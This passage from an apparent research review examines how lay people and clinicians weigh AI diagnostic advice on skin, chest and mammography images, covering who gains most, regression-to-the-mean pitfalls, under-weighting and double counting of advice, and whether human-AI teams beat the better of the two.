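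We can estimate how much accuracy untrained readers would have lost if they had been no better than chance at recognising wrong advice. They gained 21.5 points on average and lost none on wrong advice, so they gained about 27 points when the AI was right. Since 88.5% of their own answers were wrong, they must have adopted right advice in roughly 31% of the cases where they needed it. If they had adopted wrong advice just as often, they would have lost 31% of the 11.5% of answers they had right, or about 3.5 points. The observed changes were at most about 2 points, but there were fewer than 200 answers to wrong advice, too few to reliably distinguish a loss of 3.5 points from no loss.

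We can't compare the lay participants directly with the physicians because the two groups had different odds of guessing correctly and received advice from different classifiers. Lay participants would be right half the time if they guessed, but physicians had to choose among hundreds of diseases and would almost never guess correctly. Advice could therefore turn many of the lay participants' right answers into wrong ones, but almost none of the physicians'.

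To make a fairer comparison, the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. After adjustment for other characteristics, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037). It was also 7.3 points lower among people who considered themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

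This is better evidence that expertise protects people, though it relies on the same flawed definition of deference. Columbia DBMI overstates the finding by saying that the physicians' resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience. Those with 10 to 20 years of experience were less deferential than those with one to three, but those with more than 20 years were not clearly different. There is also some doubt about who took part. The preprint's statistical tables include an under-18 age category for the physicians, so at least one of them must have misreported their age or profession.

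Written explanations helped physicians least, raising the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. The order was reversed for lay people. The difference among physicians was not significant, however, so it doesn't establish that explanations make advice less useful to them. Written explanations may also have helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with these explanations and only 0.08 without AI.

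### Untrained readers of chest images

How much lay people would gain from AI advice on chest images depends partly on how accurately they classify the images without it. Some evidence about their unaided accuracy comes from crowdsourcing, in which many people label images to train AI systems.

In *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023), Duggan, Jin and colleagues used a phone app whose users compete for small cash prizes. The users watched six-second lung ultrasound clips and decided whether each showed no B-lines (bright vertical streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs), separate B-lines or merged ones. Over eight days, 426 people gave 99,238 opinions without AI advice.

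The crowd's combined answer matched the reference standard on 87.9% of 198 test clips. Six experts averaged 85.0%, even though the standard was their own majority vote. When the researchers compared each expert with the majority of the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8%, and the crowd scored 87.4%.

This does not mean that an untrained person can read lung ultrasound as well as an expert, because the study compared a group with individual experts, and a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. The researchers counted only the opinions of 114 users who had performed well, and they collected an average of about 41 opinions per clip, though seven would have been enough. Users also got feedback on some clips, so they could learn as they went, and 45% of all users reported some medical experience.

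The crowd also benefited from the mix of clips. About 70% of the test clips showed no B-lines, and the crowd was right on 99.3% of these. It recognised only half of the clips with separate B-lines, while the experts recognised 64% on average. If all three categories had counted equally, the crowd would have scored 76.1% and the experts 78.2%.

People without medical training can also label some features of chest radiographs. For *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two of the researchers, who had no medical background, looked for tubes such as chest drains on more than 4,700 images without AI advice. The researchers compared their labels for one collection with its existing labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes (breathing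 tubes through the neck) and 0.72 for chest drains, but only moderate for the two other kinds of tube.

Spotting a tube is much easier than diagnosing a disease, because a tube has a definite shape and people can recognize it without knowing what a healthy lung looks like. The two annotators had also read medical literature and guidelines first, and Cheplygina and colleagues warn that crowd workers who spend less time on the task might do worse. The researchers found that existing sets of labels for the same radiographs often conflicted on pneumonia and several other conditions, which suggests that untrained people would find these conditions very difficult to identify.

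Neither study shows how people would respond to AI advice on such images, but the break-even calculation gives some idea. Someone who can only guess whether a radiograph shows a pneumothorax is right about half the time if half of the images show one. Almost any competent AI system would improve on that. The junior radiographers in Taiwan, who did little better than chance without advice, gained more from it than any other group. But someone who is guessing cannot recognise the AI's mistakes, so they would do best to copy its answers.

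AI advice could also make crowds less useful. A majority vote works well when people make different mistakes. If everyone sees the same wrong advice and half of those who disagree with it switch to the AI's answer, as in Cao and colleagues' experiment, many people will make the same mistake, and the vote will no longer correct it.

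## Which clinicians gain from AI advice?

AI advice often helps the least skilled clinicians most when groups differ widely in training, as general practitioners and dermatologists do. Among qualified radiologists, the link between skill and benefit is much weaker. In the largest study of the question, neither years of experience nor a chest specialty predicted which radiologists benefited. An easily made statistical error can also make less skilled clinicians appear to improve when the advice doesn't help them.

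### Why weaker readers should gain more

The break-even calculation for untrained readers applies to clinicians too. For a reader who is right in a share *u* of cases alone and adopts the AI's answer in a share *s* of disagreements, whether it is right or wrong, an AI with accuracy *p* gives:

Net gain = s × (p − u)

If the AI is right 85% of the time and every reader switches to its answer in 40% of disagreements, a reader who starts at 65% accuracy gains eight percentage points, one who starts at 80% gains two, and one who starts at 90% loses two.

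The formula assumes that the AI is equally likely to be right whether the reader is right or wrong. It also uses the same *s* for everyone, but real readers differ in how readily they switch and how well they judge when to switch. A weak reader who is sure of every answer will miss much of the benefit.

Studies of skin images fit the expectation. Krakowski, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, pooled ten studies that tested clinicians with and without AI advice, from a search covering 2017 to 2022:

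| Clinicians | Sensitivity, alone → with AI | Specificity, alone → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% |
| Residents | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% |
| Others, such as primary care physicians and medical students | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% |

The non-dermatologists gained most on both measures, but they also had the most errors to correct. With the advice, they missed 39% fewer cancers, compared with 26% fewer for dermatologists. False alarms fell by about the same share in both groups, 36% for non-dermatologists and 38% for dermatologists. The three rows also come from different sets of studies, with different images and AI systems.

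*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a review, reports that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally gained most from AI advice, mainly because they missed fewer fractures.

### A test with 140 radiologists

Yu and colleagues (2024, *Nature Medicine*) looked for the same pattern among 140 of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. They measured the effect of CheXpert's advice on each radiologist's absolute probability error, in percentage points, across 15 findings.

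The effect of AI advice on individual radiologists ranged from increasing their error by 1.295 points to reducing it by 1.440 points. These changes are small, but so were the errors without AI, at about 6 to 14 points per radiologist, because most findings were absent in most patients. When radiologists judged whether a radiograph was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. The researchers had already shrunk noisy individual estimates towards the average, so chance probably doesn't explain most of this spread.

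The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would gain. A survey of 136 of the radiologists recorded whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools before. None of these characteristics predicted the overall effect. The researchers also combined all three in a model, fitted it to half of the radiologists and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The radiologists with higher predicted gains improved by 0.070 points on average, less than the 0.091 points for those with lower predicted gains. The actual effects did differ between radiologists, with group averages of +0.472 and −0.357 when the radiologists are sorted by those effects instead.

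The test could have missed a modest link, since each of the two averages has a margin of error of about 0.3 points. All the participants were radiologists, so the test provides little evidence about medical students or general practitioners.

The AI's accuracy on each case was a better predictor of whether its advice helped than any characteristic of the radiologist. When CheXpert's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points, though only 371 answers involved a gap that large.

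Radiologists became less accurate when CheXpert's probability was 20 to 60 points too high, but more accurate when it was 20 to 60 points too low. This may be because the radiologists tended to give higher probabilities than the panel in these cases, so even advice that was too low moved their estimates closer to the panel's.

### Regression to the mean

Yu and colleagues also asked whether radiologists who made larger errors on their own gained more from the advice. Correlating each radiologist's unassisted error with their gain (unassisted error minus assisted error) can mislead, because the unassisted error is part of both quantities. Any bad luck that raises it also raises the calculated gain.

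Take an invented group of radiologists who are all equally skilled, with a true average error of ten points, and an AI system whose advice has no effect on them. They read a first set of cases alone. Half of them happen to get cases that suit them badly and have an error of 12 points, while the other half are lucky and have an error of eight. Luck doesn't carry over to new cases, so both halves average ten points on everything they read afterwards:

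| | Unlucky half | Lucky half |
|---|---|---|
| Error alone, first set | 12 | 8 |
| Error with AI | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent gain, using the first set | +2 | −2 |
| Error alone, second set | 10 | 10 |
| Gain, using the second set | 0 | 0 |

When researchers use the same set of cases to rate radiologists and to measure their gain from AI advice, the AI appears to help the weak radiologists and harm the strong ones. This is *regression to the mean*, in which people with an extreme result tend to have a more ordinary one next time. The false link disappears when researchers rate the radiologists on one set of cases and measure the gain on another.

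In this example luck accounts for all the differences between radiologists, so each extra point of unassisted error brings one extra point of apparent gain, a slope of 1. If they also differ in skill, but the advice still does nothing, the false slope is smaller:

False slope = variance due to luck / (variance due to skill + variance due to luck)

In real data, Yu and colleagues found a slope of 0.357 (p < 0.001) when they used all the cases for both quantities. When they used separate cases, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. The link was significant for three individual findings, but for none of them after correction for testing 15 findings.

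The researchers left out one case at a time, so they didn't have to set aside half of their data. They calculated the radiologist's unassisted error from all the other cases and used the left-out case to measure the gain from AI. For the 33 radiologists who had read every case with and without AI, the gain was the difference in error between the two readings of that case. The other 107 had read different cases with and without AI, so the researchers compared each radiologist's error on the left-out case with that radiologist's average error on the assisted cases.

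This method, *split sampling*, underestimates any real link between baseline and gain, because the measured baseline still contains luck, which is now unrelated to the gain. If 80% of the variance in measured baselines reflects real skill, a true slope of 0.5 will look like 0.4. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the percentage from their data and dividing the slope by it.

The advice did little to narrow the gap in accuracy between radiologists. With AI, the average error was about 8 points for those who had the smallest errors on their own and about 15 points for those who had the largest.

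Studies that group readers by job title or years of experience largely avoid this problem, because neither depends on a reader's luck with the test images. The pooled results for skin cancer are therefore not an artefact of this kind.

### Accuracy and calibration together

Two equally accurate readers may use advice differently if only one knows how often they are wrong. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tested this with 732 people recruited online, who judged whether the person in each of 160 photographs was over 21. The task was not medical, but it had a clear right answer and was easy to repeat. On half of the photographs, 493 participants received advice from an AI system that was more accurate than about 94% of participants working without it. The other 239 never saw its advice.

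The researchers measured accuracy and calibration on photographs that everyone judged alone, and the effect of the advice on the other photographs. Using the same photographs for both could have created a false link between them. The advice raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. With the other measure held constant, people gained 2.2 points less if their accuracy was one standard deviation higher and 1.4 points more if their calibration was one standard deviation better.

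About 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone. With the advice, more confident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, presumably because they overrode it, while less confident people did relatively badly when it was wrong. People who had low accuracy and knew it gained the most, nearly ten points.

Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, looked for the same pattern among all 227 radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. He counted a probability above 50% as a "yes", scored the answers against the panel's, and adapted Yu and colleagues' split sampling. The table gives the change in a radiologist's gain, in percentage points of accuracy, for each extra standard deviation of the trait:

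| Traits in the model | Unassisted accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.339 (p = 0.052) | |
| Calibration only | | −0.009 (p = 0.960) |
| Both | −0.685 (p = 0.005) | +0.493 (p = 0.026) |

Each trait matters more in the joint model because accurate radiologists also tend to be well calibrated, and the two traits have opposite effects that offset each other when researchers look at only one. The figures imply a correlation of about 0.7 between the traits. A radiologist who is one standard deviation more accurate therefore tends to be about 0.7 standard deviations better calibrated, and −0.685 + 0.7 × 0.493 is about −0.34, the figure for accuracy alone. Because of this offset, a hospital that picked radiologists by calibration alone would not find the ones who gain most.

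These effects are small. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61%, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. With 15 findings per patient, that is about one more correct answer for every 13 patients. A difference of 0.685 points is about one answer for every ten patients.

The result also depends on who is included:

| Radiologists | Unassisted accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 159 who read each case once | −0.748 (p = 0.061) | +0.481 (p = 0.174) |
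| 33 who read each case in all four conditions | −0.412 (p = 0.004) | +0.153 (p = 0.302) |
| 35 who read cases alone, then again with AI | −0.697 (p = 0.052) | +0.812 (p = 0.009) |
| 140 who roughly match Yu and colleagues' sample | −0.431 (p = 0.195) | +0.337 (p = 0.246) |

The estimated effects never change direction, which is reassuring, but the evidence on calibration depends heavily on the 35 radiologists who always saw the advice on their second look at a case. Their gain therefore includes any benefit of looking twice. Without them, the effect of calibration is not significant (p = 0.132). It also narrowly misses significance when every radiologist is weighted equally (p = 0.054). Martin did not register the analysis in advance.

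It's also unclear whether calibration itself helps. For an overconfident radiologist, being better calibrated at the same accuracy just means being less sure, and people who are less sure may take more advice. When Martin replaced calibration with a measure of overconfidence, more confident radiologists gained less, but this could be chance (p = 0.121).

Martin's result is largely compatible with that of Yu and colleagues, whose slope also pointed towards larger gains for weaker radiologists. Among the 140 in the last row of the table, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −1.08 to +0.22, which includes both zero and the effect Martin found in the full sample. Less accurate radiologists probably do gain slightly more, but the difference is too small for a hospital to infer much about any one person.

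### Dermatologists and primary care physicians

The gap in skill is much wider between specialists and generalists. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. They based their main results on the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary care physicians who passed an attention check and completed at least ten images. Participants saw a photograph of a skin disease, typed up to three diagnoses, and then saw an AI system's suggestion. They could make it their leading diagnosis, add it to their list or ignore it.

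One version of the adviser was a real classifier that was right 47% of the time. The other was the same classifier after the researchers had secretly corrected many of its mistakes, which brought it to 84%, to imitate a better future system. With the real classifier, the results for the eight main diseases were:

| | Leading diagnosis right | Any listed diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% → 36% | 37% → 60% |
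| Primary care physicians | 13% → 22% | 17% → 47% |

Whether dermatologists or primary care physicians gained more depends on the measure. Both groups' accuracy on the leading diagnosis rose by nine percentage points, a relative improvement of 33% for dermatologists and 69% for primary care physicians. But the dermatologists corrected a slightly larger share of their errors, about 12% compared with 10%. On the full list of diagnoses, the primary care physicians clearly gained more, 30 points compared with 23. Clinicians could add a fourth diagnosis to the list after the advice, but this explains little of the rise, since replacing the third diagnosis with the AI's suggestion gives almost the same figures.

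Primary care physicians using the real classifier were still five points less accurate than dermatologists working alone, but with the improved version they were four points more accurate. A good enough classifier can therefore make up for a lack of specialist training on this task, at least when the specialists have no AI advice.

Without the advice, physicians were about four points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The classifier was about equally accurate on both, but its advice widened the gap by five points among primary care physicians (p = 0.008 for the leading diagnosis). Their accuracy probably still rose by roughly six points on dark skin and 11 on light skin, given an average gain of nine points, a difference of five, and dark skin in about a third of the images.

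Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, and so struggle to judge the AI's suggestion. The gap in dermatologists' accuracy between light and dark skin did not widen significantly. The difference between the two groups in how much the gap widened was significant for the full list of diagnoses (p = 0.034) but not for the leading one (p = 0.227). Among the untrained readers in Xu and colleagues' study, a classifier that was also about equally accurate on light and dark skin seemed to narrow the gap slightly, if at all, so such classifiers may either widen or narrow it.

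### Junior and senior readers

Several recent studies compared juniors and seniors within one profession. Guo and colleagues, whose eight pathologists classified lung tissue with PulmoFoundation's advice, reported the gains separately. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, published in 2025, tested 41 clinicians with PanDerm, a model for skin images, on seven kinds of skin lesion. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, had 17 radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms with and without a commercial system called FxMammo. The gains in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

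| Images | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung tissue | +12.5 | | +4.4 |
| Skin lesions | +17 | +12 | +6 |
| Mammograms | +3.1 | +4.3 | +1.6 |

The most experienced group gained least every time. But on the mammograms, the senior residents gained more than the junior ones, and neither group's AUROC improved significantly. All the radiologists in Singapore worked alone first and with AI later, so practice may have contributed to the gains, perhaps more for trainees than for consultants.

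A second experiment with PanDerm, on 128 skin conditions, suggests one reason for the pattern. Generalists changed their diagnosis after the advice in 28.6% of cases, compared with 12.9% for the dermatology group. In the formula above, less experienced readers have a lower *u* and a higher *s*, and both increase their gain. PanDerm alone was more accurate than either group was with its help, so readers who switched more often were usually right to do so.

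In their pneumothorax study, Ho and colleagues directly tested whether AI advice helped junior and senior readers differently. In their model, the advice roughly doubled the juniors' odds of a correct answer and raised the seniors' by about 40% (p = 0.03 for the difference). The p-value accounts for variation between radiographs but apparently not between individual readers, so with only nine readers in each group, it probably makes the difference look more certain than it is.

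Other studies did not find that less experienced clinicians gain more from AI. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), the link between radiologists' experience and accuracy was weak without AI support (p = 0.230) and became stronger with it. The figures imply that the study included only about 11 radiologists, so it is a weak counterexample. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, a study of tumours that have spread to the liver, found that AI raised sensitivity but left the differences between junior and senior radiologists largely unchanged.

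Starting accuracy may matter more than job title. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists test results for products that Japan has approved. In one product's test, radiologists and non-specialists started with almost the same score and improved by about the same amount, with radiologists going from 0.713 to 0.772 and non-specialists from 0.714 to 0.771. In a test on aneurysms, radiologists with less than five years of experience started well behind their seniors and gained about twice as much, going from 0.647 to 0.697 while the seniors went from 0.799 to 0.822.

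Inconsistent labels for experience make such studies hard to combine in reviews. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, on lung nodules in CT scans, found that sensitivity rose by 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors. It warns against comparing the two gains, because studies define "junior" differently and only one study reported on seniors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* also found larger gains among less experienced readers in several studies, but many of its subgroups had only one reader.

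A larger gain in sensitivity can also come with more false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study, the inexperienced radiologists' sensitivity rose by 31 points, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but if both changes are real, the advice makes these readers more accurate only when more than about a third of their patients have an aneurysm. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, the inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, so an unreliable tool could reduce juniors' accuracy the most.

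## How do readers weigh the advice against what they see?

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, CheXpert was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their answers towards its probabilities, which should usually have made them more accurate, but on average it did not. The researchers attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the advice too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated it as independent evidence although it was based on the same image. People who use AI advice often do worse than the AI alone, so some researchers propose assigning each image either to the AI or to a person.

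### When the advice helped

Whether the advice helped depended on how confident the AI's prediction was. Radiologists' errors fell when CheXpert confidently predicted that a condition was absent (a probability below 20%), and rose when the predicted probability was between 20% and 60%. Errors may also have fallen between 60% and 80%, but there were too few such cases to be sure, and fewer still above 80%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether advice helps when the AI confidently predicts that a condition is present.

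The radiologist's own confidence seemed to matter too. The researchers sorted cases by the unassisted answers of the 68 radiologists who judged the same patients with and without advice. The advice reduced errors when the radiologist had been unsure, and increased them when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

Some of this could be regression to the mean, because the researchers used the unassisted answer both to sort the cases and to measure the change. A radiologist who happened to give a healthy patient an unusually low probability will tend to give a higher one next time, even if the AI has no effect. Sorting cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem, so the pattern across levels of AI confidence is more reliable.

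### Putting numbers on the weights

To find out how radiologists combined the advice with their own evidence, Agarwal and colleagues used a model that works with log-odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a 60% chance has odds of 1.5, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of this number. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up. The model is:

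Log-odds after advice = b × AI's evidence + d × log-odds before advice

The AI's evidence is the amount by which its output should shift the reader's log-odds. A perfect reasoner gives the AI's evidence a weight of b = 1 and their own evidence a weight of d = 1. A reader with b greater than d shows automation bias. A reader with b smaller than d shows *automation neglect*, giving the AI's output less weight than it deserves relative to their own evidence.

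Radiologists gave the advice about a quarter of the weight it deserved (estimated b = 0.26) and gave their own evidence nearly the full weight it deserved (estimated d = 0.87).

Under-weighting the advice explains why readers gained less than they could have, but not why uncertain advice made them worse. A reader whose only mistake is to under-weight the advice adjusts in the right direction, but too little. If such a reader changes a yes-or-no decision, a perfect reasoner would have changed it too. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, when d = 1, this reader can never expect to do worse with advice than without it, so some other mistake must have caused the harm.

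### Counting the same evidence twice

The AI's output and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same radiograph. If a white patch on the lung affects both, the output partly repeats what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist who treats the output as separate evidence counts the patch twice. Economists call this *correlation neglect*, and Agarwal and colleagues call their more general version *signal dependence neglect*.

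Double counting can make a reader too sure, but it can also push them in the wrong direction. In an invented example, 15% of patients have an airspace opacity. A reader gives a radiograph a 60% chance of showing one, and the AI gives it 35%. Half of all patients with this pair of answers turn out to have an opacity, so the correct combined answer is 50%.

The AI's 35% should therefore make the reader less confident. When this reader gives an image 60%, the AI usually gives it more than 35%, so a figure this low suggests the patch is less worrying than it seemed.

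But a reader who forgets about the shared image compares the 35% with the base rate of 15%. The AI seems to have found something, because it considers an opacity more than twice as likely as in the average patient. Treated as independent, its evidence is:

ln(0.35 / 0.65) − ln(0.15 / 0.85) = −0.619 + 1.735 = 1.116

The reader's own log-odds are ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405. With the estimated weights, and leaving out a constant that the researchers also allow for, the result is:

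0.26 × 1.116 + 0.87 × 0.405 = 0.643

This corresponds to a probability of about 65.5%. The reader moves up by five points when they should have moved down by ten.

We can also see what each mistake would do alone:

| Reader | b | d | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoner | 1 | 1 | 50.0% |
| Under-weights the advice, but allows for the shared image | 0.26 | 1 | 57.4% |
| Gives full weight, but forgets the shared image | 1 | 1 | 82.1% |
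| Makes both mistakes, with the estimated weights | 0.26 | 0.87 | 65.5% |

In this case, a reader who gives the advice too little weight does better than one who trusts the AI fully but forgets that they both judged the same image. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more, without correcting this double counting, could make their answers worse in such cases.

### Did radiologists really do this?

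When CheXpert gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities on average if they saw it than if they didn't. A perfect reasoner would have lowered their probabilities after seeing the advice, and so would a reader who only gave it too little weight, though by less.

The researchers could not observe what each radiologist saw in an image, so they used the radiologist's unassisted probabilities as a stand-in. They trained a statistical model to predict the expert panel's verdict from these probabilities and the AI's together, which gave an estimate of how much the AI's output added. They then sorted the answers by how a reader who ignored the overlap would move. The table shows the change in average error, in percentage points:

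| Move by a reader who ignores the overlap | Share of answers | Observed change in error | Estimated change for a perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 | −23.8 |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +3.3 | −0.9 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 | −8.3 |

The observed changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero, which is the average effect that seemed puzzling. The same calculation for a perfect reasoner gives a reduction of about eight points, more than a third of the radiologists' average error. Some of that reduction would come from correcting the radiologists' own probabilities rather than from using the AI better.

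Agarwal and colleagues also compared three versions of their model. In the first, radiologists ignored the overlap. In the second, they allowed for it, and in the third, they also considered the probabilities for other conditions. The first version fitted the radiologists' answers best (p < 0.001).

But the exact weights are less certain, because they changed when the researchers first corrected the radiologists' unassisted probabilities for poor calibration: b rose to 0.59 and d fell to 0.62. By these estimates, radiologists still gave the advice less than its full weight, but only slightly less than they gave their own evidence. The version that ignores the overlap still fitted best. For the broader judgment of whether a radiograph was abnormal, the researchers could not tell from the data which version was better. They had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The finding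 that radiologists neglected shared evidence is therefore better supported than the finding that they gave the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserved.

People gave AI advice a similar weight in an experiment on a very different task. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed the answers that 643 people gave to multiple-choice questions with help from either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The advice raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, although they gave it only 0.285 of its proper weight. The experiment was a weak test of whether they ignored shared evidence, because the people and the AI systems had little evidence in common.

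It is also unclear whether people under-weight advice because they distrust the AI or because they are too sure of themselves. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people recruited online judge whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o. Participants responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have, but relied far too much on their own impressions. The researchers contrast this with the radiology experiment, where the low value of b suggested too little confidence in the AI. The cause matters in practice because showing readers evidence of the AI's accuracy would do little for those who simply overrate themselves.

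### How much weight is best?

Kong and colleagues work out how the two mistakes affect accuracy on yes-or-no questions. In their model, the reader and the AI each have a collection of clues, and the *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the reader already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar model and shows that ignoring the overlap does not reduce accuracy when there is none, because the reader is then right to assume independence.

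Here are two invented examples, calculated with Kong and colleagues' formulas. The reader is 80% accurate alone, and half of the cases are positive:

| AI alone | Overlap | Perfect reasoner with AI | Ignores overlap, full weight | Ignores overlap, quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 60% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| 75% | 90% | 80.2% | 79.6% | 80.2% |

With the stronger AI, a reader who gives the advice only a quarter of its full weight loses about two points of accuracy. With the weaker AI, which mostly repeats what the reader already knows, giving the advice full weight makes the reader slightly less accurate than working alone, and a quarter of that weight happens to be almost ideal.

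A more capable AI can make readers less accurate if they double-count the information they share with it. In the model, this can happen once the overlap exceeds 50% for readers who give the advice full weight, or about 86% for readers who give it a weight of 0.285. The best weight for a reader who ignores the overlap therefore depends on the AI and on the amount of overlap, and more trust isn't always an improvement.

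In these examples, even a perfect reasoner who combined the reader's judgment with the AI's would do little better than the more accurate of the two, because both rely on much of the same evidence. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI systems to supply what people lack. An AI that detects features of a radiograph that the radiologist misses could help more than a slightly more accurate AI that detects the same features as the radiologist.

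### Under-weighting and over-reliance

The finding that radiologists under-weight AI advice can be true even though clinicians in the wrong-advice experiments often accepted an incorrect diagnosis.

Strong advice can change a decision even when the reader gives it little weight. Suppose the base rate is 15% again, and a reader thinks there is a 40% chance of an opacity. The AI wrongly gives 95%. With b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, the reader ends up at about 70% and reports an opacity that isn't there. A researcher who counts outcomes would record this as over-reliance, although the reader gave the advice only about a quarter of its full weight. A reader who started at 5% would end up at about 21% and still reject the advice, so under-weighting protects confident readers much more than unsure ones.

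The experiments also gave different kinds of advice. CheXpert produced probabilities, many of them low or uncertain. The doctors in the experiments by Gaube and colleagues and by Dratsch and colleagues saw a definite answer from an adviser they had reason to trust, so giving it considerable weight would be reasonable. The value of b is also averaged over right and wrong advice, while the rate of over-reliance comes only from cases where the advice was wrong.

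Double counting is another reason the two findings are compatible. Readers may give the AI's evidence too little weight and still overreact, because they overestimate how much of it is new. This could happen in the largest group of answers in the table above.

An average weight also hides differences between readers, since the same hospital can have some who give the AI's advice too little weight and others who give it too much. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings overall, but some rejected about half and others accepted nearly all.

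### Does a reader with AI beat the better of the two?

Most of the experiments on medical images compare readers with and without advice. If the AI is more accurate than the reader, a harder test is whether the two together beat the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. All of them measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations:

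| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people performed better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular tool's effect.

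The last two rows suggest that people add most when they are more accurate than the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were 55% accurate alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers.

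The bird result requires some ability to tell right advice from wrong. In the simple model used for skin photographs, people who switch to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong always end up between their unaided accuracy and the AI's, so they can never beat both.

Experiments on medical images often resemble the hotel reviews. None of Ho and colleagues' groups detected pneumothorax as well with the AI as the AI did alone, and the same was true of the clinicians who used PanDerm on 128 skin conditions. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025) is a more extreme case. Three radiologists looked at abdominal radiographs of children for intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another:

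| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

The radiologists used the AI to dismiss false alarms, but not to find the cases they were missing. Much of the improvement in specificity came from one radiologist, who had raised many false alarms without the AI. With only three readers, these results may not be typical, but we would expect them if readers accepted the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones.

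Despite these results, readers may still have something to add. Guo and colleagues compared five image classifiers with radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays, and found that each classifier contained useful information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. Combining the two is difficult, and a formula may do it better than a person.

In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026), four radiologists read mammograms before and after seeing an AI's interpretation. The researchers also tried fixed rules for combining the radiologists' readings with the AI's. The best rule raised the AUROC by 5.4% over unaided radiologists and also beat the AI alone. Another test would probably show a smaller gain, because the study had only four readers and the researchers picked the best of several approaches after seeing the results.

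People might also learn to combine the evidence better. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. People and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone with feedback (g = +0.12) and slightly worse without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

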